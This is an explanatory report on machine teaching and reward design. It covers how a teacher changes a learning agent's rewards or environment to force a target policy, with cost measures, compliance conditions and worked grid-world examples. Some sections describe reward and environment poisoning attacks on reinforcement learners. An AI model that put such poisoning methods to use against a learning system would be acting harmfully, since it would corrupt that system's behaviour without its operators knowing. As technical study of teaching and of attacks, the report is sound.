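# Machine teaching: steering a learning agent exactly or approximately toward target behaviour

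## The teacher, the learner and the cost of changing rewards

Machine teaching is the study of how to choose what a learner receives so that it ends up with a model, or a way of behaving, that a teacher has picked in advance. This reverses machine learning, where an algorithm searches for a model that fits the data it is given. Teachers already know the model they want but cannot install it directly in the learner, so they look for data that will lead the learner to it. A geologist who can sort rocks at a glance is in this position with a student, as is an attacker who sends crafted emails to a spam filter until its threshold shifts. Both examples come from *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (2018), in which Zhu, Singla and colleagues tried to organise the field around a single optimisation problem.

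The same reversal applies to an agent that learns from reward. Parents want a child to come straight home, and a shop wants its customers to write reviews. Neither can choose the other's actions, but both can change the rewards for them. Economists and computer scientists call the party that changes the rewards a principal, a designer, an interested party or, when its aims are hostile, an attacker. The mathematics is largely the same for all of them.

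### The general problem

Zhu and colleagues use a simple example to show how much a teacher can help. A learner must locate a threshold between 0 and 1, where points below the threshold are negative and all others are positive. If the labelled points are drawn at random, the learner needs on the order of 1,000 of them to place the threshold within 0.001. If it can choose which points to ask about, it needs about ten, because it can halve the remaining interval each time. A teacher who knows the threshold needs only two points, a negative one just below it and a positive one just above it, no more than 0.001 apart.

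The teacher needs only two points to convey the threshold to within any permitted error, however small, but no finite number is enough to convey it exactly, because a finite set of points always leaves a gap in which other thresholds fit equally well. Exact teaching can therefore require far more points than nearly exact teaching.

In its general form, the teacher chooses a teaching set D to

minimise TeachingCost(D), subject to TeachingRisk(θ̂) ≤ τ, where θ̂ = Learner(D).

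Here θ̂ is what the learner ends up with, TeachingRisk measures how dissatisfied the teacher is with it, and τ is the tolerance, which is zero in exact teaching and positive in approximate teaching. A teacher with a fixed budget can instead cap the cost and minimise the risk. The risk can be defined without a target model, for example as the learner's error on a test if the teacher cares only about results.

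The exact version is the older one. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, asked how few labelled examples a helpful teacher must reveal before only one candidate rule remains. For a class C of rules, each of which sorts instances into positive and negative, they defined the teaching dimension as

For each rule c in a class C, there is a shortest sequence of examples that fits c and no other rule in C. The teaching dimension, TD(C), is the length of the longest of these sequences.

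This is the general problem above with τ set to zero and cost equal to the number of examples. Rectangles on a flat grid have a teaching dimension of six. The teacher shows two opposite corners as positive examples and one negative example just outside each of the four sides. Some classes that look simpler need many more examples. Suppose a class contains one rule that accepts every instance and, for each instance, another rule that rejects only that instance. To teach the rule that accepts everything, the teacher must show every instance. If that rule is removed from the class, a single example is enough to teach any of the others.

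Goldman and Kearns required the examples to work for any learner that fits its data, so that teacher and learner could not agree on a private code. They also noted a looser variant, in which the examples need only eliminate rules that are not close to the target. Finding the shortest sequence of examples for a given target is equivalent to the minimum set cover problem, which is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large instance in a reasonable time. The general problem is also hard in this way, because the teacher's optimisation problem contains the learner's.

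### The learner's world

The standard setting for an agent that acts over time is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function R, transition probabilities P(s, a, s′) for moving from state s to state s′ after action a, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less.

Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*, used a four-by-four grid in which a child walks home from school. School is the top-left square and home is the bottom-right. A park is on the top row, two squares to the right of the school, and the rest is road. At each step the child moves to a neighbouring square or stays put. From home, the child can only move into a final state where nothing more happens. The discount factor is 0.7, so a reward one step away is worth 0.7 of the same reward now.

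Zhang and Parkes drew the child's rewards at random, between 0.5 and 1.5 for the park and between 1 and 2 for home. For simplicity, we will assume that the park gives 1 for every step the child spends there, home gives 2 once, and all other squares give nothing.

A policy π names an action for every state. Its value from a state is the expected sum of discounted rewards that follow:

V^π(s) = R(s) + γ · Σ P(s, π(s), s′) · V^π(s′), summing over the next states s′.

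Staying in the park forever is worth 1 + 0.7 + 0.49 + …, or 3.33, to a child already there. From school, two steps away, it is worth 0.49 × 3.33 = 1.63. Going home takes six steps whether or not the child walks through the park, and is worth 0.73 if he does and 0.24 if he doesn't. The child therefore goes to the park and stays there, because that is worth the most.

The Q value of an action is the value of taking it once and following the policy afterwards. In the park, the Q value is 3.33 for staying and 2.63 for stepping down onto the road and then returning. An optimal policy picks an action with the highest Q value in every state.

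*Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (Banihashem, Singla and colleagues, 2022) also uses occupancy and score. The occupancy of a state is the discounted share of time that the learner spends there. For the child who settles in the park, it is 0.30 for the school, 0.21 for the road square in between and 0.49 for the park. The score ρ of a policy is the sum of its rewards weighted by occupancy. Here it is 0.49, which equals the value from the start multiplied by 1 − γ. The other 13 squares have zero occupancy, so what the policy prescribes there doesn't affect what anyone observes, and a teacher may or may not care about it.

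### Demonstrations, rewards and surroundings

A teacher can try to change a learner's policy by demonstrating good behaviour. In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner infers a reward function that would explain the demonstrations, then plans with it. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) applies the general teaching problem to this case. The demonstrations are the teaching set, and the problem can be posed exactly or approximately. Zayanov, Melo and Lopes (2023), in *Interactively Teaching an Inverse Reinforcement Learner with Limited Feedback*, count teaching as successful once the gap between the value of the learner's policy and the best achievable value is below a chosen threshold.

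Such a learner takes its reward function from the teacher. The child in the grid already has one, and he likes the park. Anyone who teaches him by reward must outweigh that preference, so the size of the incentive matters as well as its direction. As Zhang and Parkes (2008) point out in *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation*, a five-dollar discount will not sell a car. Classical reward shaping adds rewards to speed up learning without changing the optimal policy, whereas the teacher here wants to make a different policy optimal.

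A teacher can also change the agent's surroundings. Zhang, Chen and Parkes, in *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent*, include obstacles in a robot's path and the layout of a website among the things a teacher might alter. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, treat such changes as changes to the transition probabilities. In stock management, for example, supply and demand drive the transitions, and someone may find it easier to influence supply and demand than to change the rewards. From here on, this report covers changes to rewards and surroundings, but not demonstrations, which are a separate field.

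Here the general problem's teaching set becomes a changed reward function or a changed environment, and the learner outputs a policy. The cost must also be redefined, and the literature contains two definitions.

### Two ways to count the cost

If Δ(s) is the incentive the teacher attaches to state s, the payment cost is the expected discounted sum of the incentives the learner collects from the start state while following the taught policy. Zhang and Parkes cap this sum at a budget and forbid negative incentives.

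Modification cost is the distance between the original reward function and the changed one, measured over all state-action pairs. Banihashem and colleagues use the L2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Rakhsha and colleagues define a broader family of costs. For each pair, they take a weighted sum of the absolute change in reward and the total change in transition probabilities, then apply any ℓp norm across the pairs. The ℓ1 norm adds up these weighted sums, while the ℓ∞ norm keeps only the largest.

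Three interventions on the child's grid show how far the two costs can diverge.

| Intervention | What the child then does | Payment cost | Modification cost (L2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus of 8 on reaching home | Walks through the park and on home | 0.94 | 8 |
| Bonus of 0.5 for each step spent waiting at school | Stays at school | 1.67 | 0.5 |
| Cut of 1.1 to the reward of all four actions in the park | Walks home around the park | 0 | 2.2 |

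The home bonus is a large change to the reward function, but the child collects it only once, after six steps, when its discounted value is 0.7⁶ × 8 = 0.94. The school bonus changes a single entry by half a unit and has the smallest modification cost of the three, but it costs the most in payments because the child collects it at every step for ever. The cut to the park costs nothing in payments because the child never goes there. It is also the only one of the three changes that keeps him out of the park on the way home, but Zhang and Parkes's ban on fines would exclude it.

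Which cost to use depends on who the teacher is. A parent or a firm pays real incentives and has little reason to care how strange the reward function is in states the learner never visits. An attacker who wants to escape notice does care, as does a designer who thinks the original rewards describe the task well and wants to stay near them.

Results measured in one cost therefore can't be compared directly with results measured in the other, and even costs with the same name may be on different scales. The cut to the park has a cost of 4.4 in the ℓ1 norm, 2.2 in ℓ2 and 1.1 in ℓ∞, while the home bonus has a cost of 8 in all three. For a learner that is still learning, Rakhsha and colleagues use the average cost per time step instead.

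### The standard model of the learner

Nearly all of this work assumes a learner that maximises the reward it faces without considering the teacher. In *Enabling Environment Design*, Zhang and Parkes state the model as seven assumptions. States and actions are finite, and rewards are bounded. The learner can compute an optimal policy, and the teacher can observe that policy. The learner plans with the sum of its own reward and the incentives, and its own reward does not change over time. Finally, the learner is myopic about the teacher, meaning that it does not consider how its present behaviour might affect later incentives.

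A teacher needs a model of the learner because the same input produces different results in different learners. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a learner fits a line through the origin by ridge regression, which shrinks the slope toward zero, more strongly as a penalty weight rises. A teacher who wants a slope of 1 and believes the weight is 1 shows the learner one point at x = 1 with a label of 2, which is high enough to offset the shrinkage. If the weight is really 2, the learner arrives at a slope of two-thirds. Teaching by reward requires less knowledge of the learner. Rakhsha and colleagues' attacker must know the original rewards and transitions but not the learner's algorithm, provided that the algorithm finds good policies.

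Myopia is a less plausible assumption when teacher and learner interact repeatedly. A child who noticed that the bonus grew every time he lingered in the park would have a reason to linger. Zhang and Parkes concede that the assumptions of perfect planning, stable preferences and myopia are all difficult to satisfy, but they expect no major problems from mild violations.

How much suboptimality the teacher can tolerate in the learner depends on how far the target policy's score exceeds the next best. With a bonus of 8, walking on home scores just under 0.50 and staying in the park scores 0.49. Banihashem and colleagues assume that the learner may settle for any policy whose score is within some ε of the best, so with ε at 0.01 this child could still stay in the park. A bonus of 9 widens the gap to about 0.045, which rules out staying in the park but raises the payment cost from 0.94 to 1.06.

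## What counts as compliance

A bonus of 8 for reaching home brings the child home by way of the park. This satisfies parents who asked only that he come home, but not parents who asked him to keep out of the park. A teacher therefore has to decide which policies are acceptable before looking for the smallest change to the rewards that produces one. The strictest standard requires a specific action in every state. Under the loosest, the teacher weighs disobedience against the size of the change needed to prevent it, and may tolerate it.

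### One target policy

Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, use the strictest condition. Their teacher is an attacker who alters the rewards in a data set before the learner plans from it. If π† is the target policy and ε the margin, the attack succeeds only when

Q(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) + ε for every state s and every action a other than π†(s).

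Exact compliance permits no deviation. A learner that would take the wrong action in a single state it never reaches fails, just like a learner that ignores the target everywhere, and the teacher can't tell from the result how much harm either one does. The condition also does not test whether the target is a good one, so a teacher who picks a poor policy will get a learner that follows it exactly.

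Rakhsha and colleagues instead compare the scores of whole policies, and require ρ(π†) ≥ ρ(π) + ε for every other policy π. This works because they assume every policy visits every state, so a single different action anywhere can change the score. That assumption fails in the child's grid. Two policies that differ only in a square the child never enters have the same score under any rewards, so no teacher can separate them by ε. In such a world the teacher must either compare Q values state by state or ignore the squares the child never enters.

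Banihashem and colleagues formalize the second option. Let OPT(R̂, ε) be the set of policies that score less than ε below the best policy under the changed reward R̂. Their slightly suboptimal learner might choose any policy in this set, so the teacher succeeds if all of them agree with π† in every state that π† visits.

This can require a much smaller incentive. Suppose the parents want the child to wait at school, and their only tool is a bonus for each step he waits there. If he starts at school, any bonus above 0.49 keeps him there. If he must also come back to school from every other square except home, the bonus has to exceed 1.89. The two squares next to home require the largest bonus, because going home from them is worth 1.4 to him and school is five steps away.

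However, the smaller bonus of 0.5 will not bring the child back if a friend drags him to the park, and parents who only ever see him waiting at school cannot discover this. A teacher can also choose which states matter regardless of the path the learner takes. *Policy teaching through reward function learning* (Zhang, Parkes and Chen, 2009) mostly studies a fully specified target, but it extends its methods to partial target policies, which leave some of the learner's choices open.

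### Any admissible policy

Some teachers have a clearer idea of which behaviour to prevent than of which behaviour they want. Banihashem and colleagues let such a teacher list the allowed actions in each state. A policy is admissible if it takes an allowed action in every state it visits, and the teacher succeeds if every policy in OPT(R̂, ε) is admissible.

The learner may do anything the teacher has not forbidden. It may even plan to take a forbidden action in a state it never reaches. Banihashem and colleagues add that, in practice, a teacher could count a state as visited only when its occupancy exceeds some small threshold. The learner could then occasionally take a forbidden action without breaking the rule.

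A teacher who checks only for forbidden actions cannot tell a useful policy from a useless one. Suppose the parents forbid every action that leads into the park. Of the three interventions in the earlier table, the cut to the park's reward and the bonus for waiting at school would both satisfy them. The school bonus changes the rewards less, but it leaves the child standing at school forever. To avoid this, Banihashem and colleagues add a second term to the teacher's objective that favours admissible policies with a high score under the original rewards. Allowing many policies also makes the smallest sufficient change much harder to compute.

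### Value, budgets and weights

Zhang and Parkes do not name any policy, allowed or forbidden. They give the teacher a reward function G of their own and a budget D, and solve

maximise V_G(start), subject to V_Δ(start) ≤ D,

where V_G is what the learner's policy is worth to the teacher and V_Δ is what the teacher pays for it. The policy must be optimal for the learner once the incentives Δ are in place. Zhang and Parkes have in mind a schoolteacher with a limited supply of gold stars, who would be happy with several methods of study but does not know in advance which of them the stars can buy.

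This form permits every deviation that the budget cannot prevent. Parents who cannot penalize the child must offer him a reward of at least 0.908 to get him home, because staying in the park is worth that much more to him than walking home through it. With a smaller budget, the problem still has an optimal solution, but the child doesn't come home in it. Because V_G is a sum, a policy that does something terrible once can still have the highest value if it does enough good elsewhere.

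The loosest form has no fixed budget. Zhu and colleagues minimise teaching risk plus η times teaching cost, where η is the extra risk the teacher would accept to save one unit of cost. *Cultivating Desired Behaviour* (Rabinovich, Dufton and colleagues, 2010) applies the same idea to a teacher who changes the learner's environment. It compares what happens with an ideal in which the learner follows the target policy in the original environment. The cost rises when the learner departs from the target and when the teacher alters the environment to prevent this. The same total can therefore come from a learner that obeys in a heavily altered environment or one that disobeys in the original.

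A learner will rarely satisfy any of the strict conditions at first, so the teacher also has to decide when to measure compliance. Rakhsha and colleagues use the share of steps on which the learner's action differs from the target action. A share of 1% could mean that the learner deviates once every hundred steps throughout the run, or that it deviates on every step in the first hundredth of the run and never afterwards. *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (Huang, Thoma and colleagues, 2024) evaluates only the learners' final policies, so earlier deviations do not count. Success can be measured by closeness to a target policy or by the learners' total utility.

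*Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (2025), which studies very large populations of learners, requires the total shortfall to grow more slowly than time. The average shortfall then falls to zero, but the deviations may never stop. If the target behaviour is not an equilibrium under the learners' own rewards, some of them would gain by departing from it, so the teacher has to keep paying them to maintain it.

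### Three actions and a threshold

An example with a single state shows how these choices affect the modification cost. A learner chooses repeatedly among three actions, a, b and c, with rewards of 10, 9 and 4. Its choice doesn't affect what happens next, so it takes the action with the highest reward. The teacher wants c to have the highest reward by a margin of 1 and measures modification cost in the L2 norm.

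Let x be the highest reward that any rival of c may keep. The teacher should leave alone any rival that already pays x or less, lower the others to x and no further, and raise c to x + 1. The squared cost is then

(10 − x)² + (9 − x)² + (x + 1 − 4)².

It is smallest where its derivative is zero, which is when (10 − x) + (9 − x) = x − 3, so the cuts to the rivals must add up to the rise in the target. This gives x = 7.33. The teacher lowers a by 2.67 and b by 1.67, and raises c by 4.33 to 8.33, at a cost of √(2.67² + 1.67² + 4.33²) = 5.35.

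Forcing b is much easier. The threshold is now 9, so c is already below it and the teacher can leave it alone. Lowering a from 10 to 9 and raising b from 9 to 10 costs √2, or 1.41. With a general margin ε, the teacher has to close a gap of 1 and then open a gap of ε in the other direction. The cheapest way is to split the total change of 1 + ε equally between a and b, so the cost is

√(2 × ((1 + ε)/2)²) = (1 + ε)/√2.

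This holds for any margin up to 11. Beyond that, the threshold falls below 4 and the teacher has to lower c as well.

Now suppose that either b or c is acceptable. The teacher only has to stop the learner from choosing a, and the smallest intervention that does this is still to promote b, with a size of 1.41. Banihashem and colleagues prove more generally that, when actions do not influence transitions, no admissible policy takes a smaller intervention to force than the one that chooses the allowed action with the highest reward in each state.

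Accepting either action can also lower the teacher's cost. Suppose that b and c both had a reward of 9.9. To force b alone, the teacher would have to push both a and c a full unit below it, at a cost of 0.86. A teacher who accepts either b or c needs only a one-unit gap between b and a, at a cost of 0.78. The learner may then pick c, which is now close behind b, but that also counts as compliance.

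The general threshold rule from Banihashem and colleagues has one further ingredient, the occupancy μ(s) of the state. In each state that the learner visits, x solves

Σ [R(s, a) − x]⁺ = x − R(s, target) + ε/μ(s),

where the sum runs over the rival actions and [·]⁺ turns negative numbers into zero. The teacher lowers to x every rival that pays more than x, and raises the target to x + ε/μ(s). In the example the learner is always in the same state, so μ is 1. If the state took up only a tenth of the learner's discounted time, a score margin of 1 would require a reward gap of 10, and forcing b would cost 7.78 instead of 1.41. The margin used by Ma and colleagues applies to Q values and is the same in every state, so it would still require a gap of 1. Two teachers who both set ε to 1 can therefore be asking for very different things.

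### Margin and tolerance

The symbol ε causes a second and worse confusion. Ma, Rakhsha, Banihashem and their colleagues use it for a margin, the amount by which the target policy must beat its rivals by the learner's assessment. In Zhu and colleagues' constrained problem, and in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, it is a tolerance, the amount by which the result may fall short by the teacher's assessment. Huang and colleagues also use it for a tolerance, the largest steering gap the teacher will accept.

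A larger margin can only raise the minimum cost of changing the rewards, because it rules out some changes that used to be good enough. A larger tolerance can only lower that cost, because it accepts some behaviour that used to count as failure. Suppose that actions a, b and c are worth 0, 6 and 10 to the teacher, so b falls short of c by 4 and a by 10. The table gives the minimum cost for several combinations of margin and tolerance.

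| Shortfall tolerated | Acceptable actions | Margin 0.5 | Margin 1 | Margin 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | c | 4.95 | 5.35 | 6.16 |
| 4 | b, c | 1.06 | 1.41 | 2.12 |
| 10 | a, b, c | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In this example, the tolerance matters far more than the margin. Raising the tolerance from 0 to 4 saves 3.94 at a margin of 1, while halving the margin saves only 0.40 if the teacher requires c.

The bottom row has zero cost because the teacher has nothing left to prevent. Requiring a does have a cost, even though the learner already chooses it. When the required margin is 2, a leads b by only half that amount, and widening the gap costs 0.71. Banihashem and colleagues likewise note that forcing an already optimal policy still has a cost, because the teacher must create the required gap.

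A teacher can't avoid the problem by setting the margin to zero. If b only has to have a strictly higher value than a, the teacher can bring the cost as close to 0.71 as they like, but at exactly 0.71 the two actions tie and the learner may choose either. No successful change therefore has the lowest cost, since another always costs slightly less. Ma and colleagues introduce their margin for this reason, and acknowledge that it makes the problem stricter and may raise the cost of the solution. A larger tolerance can't make up for a margin that is too small for the learner if the learner may then choose an action the teacher can't accept.

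### Cheaper but worse

If the margin and the measure of cost stay the same, loosening the requirement cannot raise the minimum cost, because every reward change that met the stricter requirement also meets the looser one. It can, however, lead to worse behaviour. A teacher who accepts b or c lowers the cost by 3.94 but gets an action worth 6 instead of 10.

The loss arises because this teacher and the learner rank the actions differently. If the teacher wanted a high score under the original rewards, as it does for Banihashem and colleagues, b would be both easier to force than c and a better outcome, so insisting on c would be a mistake.

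Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on the exchange rate η. At a margin of 1, the sum of shortfall and weighted cost is 10 for a, 4 + 1.41η for b and 5.35η for c. The teacher should force c if η is below about 1.02, force b if it is between 1.02 and 4.24, and accept a by leaving the learner alone if it is higher. A teacher with a fixed budget for modification cost would choose c if the budget is at least 5.35, b if it is at least 1.41 but less than 5.35, and a if it is less than 1.41.

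But a budget and a weight aren't always interchangeable, because a weighted sum can skip a compromise that a teacher with a budget would take. Suppose b is worth only 2 to the teacher. With a budget of 3, the teacher still chooses b, because it is the best action within reach. But b doesn't have the smallest total at any value of η. At low values c has the smallest total, and at high values a does. The switch comes at about 1.87, where b still has the largest total of the three.

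Huang and colleagues offer a guarantee for their weighted objective, in which the weight β multiplies success instead of cost. The solution is always Pareto optimal, meaning that no other strategy reduces the cost or the steering gap without increasing the other. If the teacher knows how the learners update their policies, and some strategy can reduce the gap to ε, then the gap stays within ε + ε′ when β is at least the teacher's maximum possible total payment divided by ε′. At that weight, no saving can make up for an extra gap of more than ε′.

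### Choosing a requirement

A teacher who knows the best behaviour and can write it down should usually name it as the target. Compliance is then easy to check by comparing actions, and the smallest change that achieves it is comparatively easy to compute. Whether to require the target behaviour in every state or only in the visited ones depends on how likely the learner is to leave the path. If a slippery floor or interference from others could push the learner off it, covering the other states gives protection, though it takes a larger change.

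If the teacher doesn't know which behaviour is best, or which behaviour the learner can be induced to adopt, naming a target may waste most of the effort. A teacher who insists on c in the example spends nearly four times as much as one who would also accept b, and on a limited budget may get neither. In that case, it is better to state how much each outcome is worth and let the optimisation find the policy.

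A weighted sum is poorly suited to intolerable acts, because with any finite weight it can still favour allowing them. If a were dangerous and the teacher had recorded its shortfall as 10, an η of 5 would leave the learner doing it. The teacher could record a bigger shortfall, but to choose one big enough, it would need to know roughly how hard the act is to prevent. Forbidding the act avoids this calculation. The teacher can still use a value or a weight to choose among the remaining policies, as Banihashem and colleagues do.

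Values and weights also require a measurable shortfall. A firm can calculate the value of a lost sale, and a tutor can use test scores. Setting a weight takes more information than setting a budget, because the teacher must decide how much shortfall is worth a unit of cost, and there is no natural way to convert a distance between reward functions into such units. Parents who can say only that the park is unacceptable and the road is fine can define an admissible set but not a tolerance.

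## Forcing one exact policy

Planning for a learner that maximises reward is difficult because the value of each action depends on a maximum over later actions. The value of stepping into the park, for example, depends on the best thing the child can do there, and changing the rewards may change what that is. A teacher with a fixed target policy avoids this difficulty. If the intervention works, the learner will follow the target from the next state onwards, so the teacher can compute every value under the target policy and then require that no other action has a higher value than the target action.

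### From rewards to linear inequalities

Ma and colleagues test their method on a world with two states, A and B. In either state, the learner can stay for a reward of 1 or move to the other state for a reward of 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying forever is worth 10 and moving once and then staying is worth 9, so the learner stays. The teacher wants it to move at every step.

Let m be the changed reward for moving out of a state and t the changed reward for staying there. Under the target policy the learner alternates between the states, so

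V(A) = m_A + 0.9 · V(B) and V(B) = m_B + 0.9 · V(A).

These are two linear equations, and solving them gives V(A) = (m_A + 0.9 · m_B)/0.19. If the learner stays in A once and then returns to the target policy, it gets t_A + 0.9 · V(A). Moving must beat this by the margin ε. After substituting for V(A) and V(B), the requirement in state A becomes

0.526 · m_A + 0.474 · m_B − t_A ≥ ε.

State B gives the same inequality with the letters exchanged. In any finite world whose transitions stay fixed, the target policy's values are weighted sums of the rewards, so each comparison between the target action and another action is one linear inequality. There are |S| × (|A| − 1) of these inequalities, where |S| is the number of states and |A| is the number of actions.

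A reward function that satisfies all the constraints always exists. Ma and colleagues prove this by constructing one that gives (1 − γ)ε for the target action in every state and −γε for any other action. Following the target policy from any state then has value ε, while deviating once and then returning to it has value −γε + γε = 0.

### Payments and modifications

Choosing inputs so that a given answer becomes optimal is known as inverse optimisation. Zhang and colleagues place the teacher's problem in this class, and point out that it becomes a linear program when the objective and the constraints are all linear and the constraints are not exponentially many. Payments meet these conditions. If Δ(s, a) is the bonus for taking action a in state s, a teacher who cannot impose fines should

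minimise V_Δ(start), subject to

V_Δ(s) = Δ(s, π†(s)) + γ · Σ P(s, π†(s), s′) · V_Δ(s′) for every state s,

Q(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) + ε for every state s and every rival action a,

Δ(s, a) ≥ 0.

The Q values here are those of the target policy under the original rewards plus the bonuses. If the minimum exceeds the teacher's budget, the teacher cannot force the target policy.

With no margin, the minimum total bonus equals the value that the learner gives up by obeying. A smaller bonus wouldn't be enough because bonuses never make the learner's old options worse, and a larger one isn't needed because the teacher can raise the value of each target action just enough to match the best action in that state. A child who waits at school gives up the 1.63 he would have had from the park, and a bonus of 0.49 per step is worth the same in total.

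A teacher who can attach bonuses only to states has less control. The child collects the bonus on a square whatever he does next, so it affects his decision to come to the square but not directly his choice of action there. To draw him out of the park with a bonus on the road square just below it, the parents would need 2.65, but any bonus above 0.29 makes him prefer standing on that square to walking home. A bonus at home avoids this problem because he can collect it only once. But it can't make him prefer one of two equally short routes to the other, so if the target policy specifies the route, the parents must add a bonus somewhere along it.

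To find the smallest modification, Ma and colleagues keep the same inequalities, drop the ban on fines and minimise the distance between the old rewards and the new. This is a convex program for any ℓp norm with p of at least 1, so a standard solver can find the global minimum. In the two-state world with a margin of 1, the best solution treats both states alike, and the inequalities reduce to m − t ≥ 1. The rewards start at m = 0 and t = 1, so the teacher raises m by 1 and lowers t by 1 in both states. The L2 distance between the old and new rewards is then 2.

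Restricting the teacher to bonuses or to cuts gives different solutions for the same target and margin.

| Changes allowed | Reward for moving | Reward for staying | Payment cost | Modification cost (L2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonuses and cuts | 1 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Bonuses only | 2 | 1 | 20 | 2.83 |
| Cuts only | 0 | −1 | 0 | 2.83 |

Without a margin, a teacher who can only give bonuses would give 10, so the margin accounts for half of the 20 in the table.

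### Why reward shaping cannot teach a new policy

Potential-based reward shaping also changes a learner's rewards, but it cannot satisfy these inequalities unless the original rewards already do. In this method, from *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999), the designer assigns each state s a number φ(s), called its potential. A learner that moves from s to s′ then receives an extra reward of γφ(s′) − φ(s).

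Over a path that starts in s₀ and continues through s₁ and s₂, the extra rewards add up to

[γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀)] + γ[γφ(s₂) − φ(s₁)] + …

Each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount, so only −φ(s₀) remains. Every policy loses the same amount of return from a given starting state, so the Q values of all actions in that state shift equally and the gaps between them don't change. To teach a new policy, the teacher has to reverse at least one of those gaps.

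Ma and colleagues tried shaping in the two-state world, with a potential of 10 in both states. The reward for staying fell from 1 to 0, and the reward for moving fell from 0 to −1. All four rewards changed by 1, so the L2 norm of the change was 2, the same as in the successful intervention, but staying still earned 1 more than moving. Shaping did speed up planning. Value iteration, which repeatedly updates the values until they settle, needed only one pass. A teacher could therefore change the rewards in some other way to make the target policy optimal, then use shaping to speed up planning.

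### One state at a time

If the margin applies to scores instead of Q values, the target must beat every other policy, but the teacher needs to check only the target's neighbours, the policies that differ from it in exactly one state. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) prove this in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, the shorter first version of the work described earlier. In a world with 100 states and two actions, the teacher therefore checks 100 policies instead of more than 10³⁰.

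Their proof relies on an identity. If π′ is the neighbour that takes action a in state s, then

ρ(π†) − ρ(π′) = μ′(s) · [Q(s, π†(s)) − Q(s, a)],

where μ′(s) is the occupancy of s under the neighbour and the Q values belong to the target. If the target outscores every neighbour, all of the gaps in brackets are positive, so the target is the only optimal policy.

The margin also holds against policies that differ from the target in several states. Any such policy scores lower than the target, so in at least one state where they differ, switching the policy to the target's action does not lower its score. Repeating this until only one difference remains gives a neighbour of the target that scores at least as high as the original policy. The target beats this neighbour by at least ε, so it beats the original policy by at least ε too.

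The argument works only if every policy visits every state, which isn't true in the child's grid. Suppose the parents offer 0.25 for each step the child waits at school, and their target policy also brings him back to school from every other square. Waiting is worth 0.83. If he changes his behaviour only at school, he walks to the next square, turns round and earns nothing. If he changes it only in some other square, his score stays the same because he never gets there. No neighbour outscores the target, but a policy that differs in three squares takes him to the park and keeps him there, which is worth 1.63.

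Comparing Q values state by state reveals this. In the park, returning to school at once has a Q value of 1.41, but staying for one step first has a Q value of 1.99.

### What drives the cost

Both groups bound the size of the smallest modification in terms of the original world, so a teacher can estimate it before solving anything. Ma and colleagues start from the original optimal Q values. In each state, they take the amount by which the best rival action beats the target action, and add ε. Let G be the largest of these sums, or zero if none is positive. Their learner averages the rewards recorded in a data set, and the teacher's cost covers every record. If the data set has T records, and at least n for each state-action pair, the cost satisfies

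½(1 − γ) · G · n^(1/p) ≤ cost ≤ ½(1 + γ) · G · T^(1/p).

For the upper bound, the teacher raises the target's Q values by G/2 and lowers all the others by G/2, which changes no reward by more than (1 + γ)G/2. For the lower bound, a gap of G between two Q values has to close, so at least one of them must move by G/2 or more. Because a Q value adds up discounted rewards over time, it can move by at most 1/(1 − γ) times the largest change in reward, so some reward must change by at least (1 − γ)G/2.

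In the two-state world, G is 2, and the true cost of 2 lies between bounds of 0.1 and 3.8. The bounds move further apart as γ approaches 1. A patient learner might be easy to redirect, because a small change in reward adds up over many steps, but whether it adds up depends on details that G does not capture.

Rakhsha and colleagues use the target policy's own Q values under the original rewards. For each rival action they define

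χ(s, a) = [Q(s, a) − Q(s, π†(s)) + ε/μ′(s)]⁺,

which is how far the rival's Q value must fall. The smallest modification costs at most the ℓp norm of all the χ values. The teacher can always achieve this by cutting each rival's reward by its χ and leaving the target's rewards alone. The target's values don't depend on the rewards of actions it never takes, so each cut can be calculated separately. The cuts in the last row of the table above follow the same rule, except that the margin there applies to Q values.

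The lower bound is α/2 times the largest χ. Here α is the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions of any two state-action pairs, so it is high when the learner's choices have little influence on its next state. In the worlds that Rakhsha and colleagues simulate, an action works 90% of the time and otherwise sends the learner to a random state. Any two actions therefore overlap by at least 0.1, and the lower bound is 0.05 times the largest χ. In the ℓ∞ norm, that is a twentieth of the upper bound. In a deterministic world such as the child's grid, α is zero, so the lower bound is zero too. The extended version by Rakhsha and colleagues has a lower bound for discounted learners that includes a 1 − γ term, so it stays above zero even when α is zero.

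### Grid worlds and chains

Ma and colleagues also solved the program for two grid worlds with walls, using a Q margin of 0.1. In the first, the learner receives a reward of −1 on most squares, −10 on grey squares, and 2 for reaching the goal. The original optimal policy avoids the grey squares, but the target policy takes a shorter route across two of them. The smallest modification had an L2 norm of 2.64, compared with 21.61 for the original reward function. It raised the rewards along the target route and lowered those along the old one, mostly near the start.

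Minimising the ℓ1 norm instead changed only one reward. The learner stays at the goal forever once it arrives, and originally earns nothing there. The solution added 3.27 to the reward for taking the target action, "go up", at the goal, so the learner could collect this amount at every step there. This made it worth crossing the grey squares to arrive sooner.

Ma and colleagues call the change of 3.27 small because the original rewards have an ℓ1 norm of 105. But that norm includes every action in every square, and 3.27 is more than the learner originally got for reaching the goal. As with the bonus for waiting at school, a small change to the rewards could mean large payments.

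In the second grid, the learner can choose between a nearby goal worth 1 and a more distant one worth 2, and each step subtracts 1. The reward change that redirected it to the distant goal had an ℓ2 norm of 0.38, compared with 11.09 for the original rewards. The ℓ1 solution had a norm of 1.05 and changed the rewards of 12 of the 124 state-action pairs.

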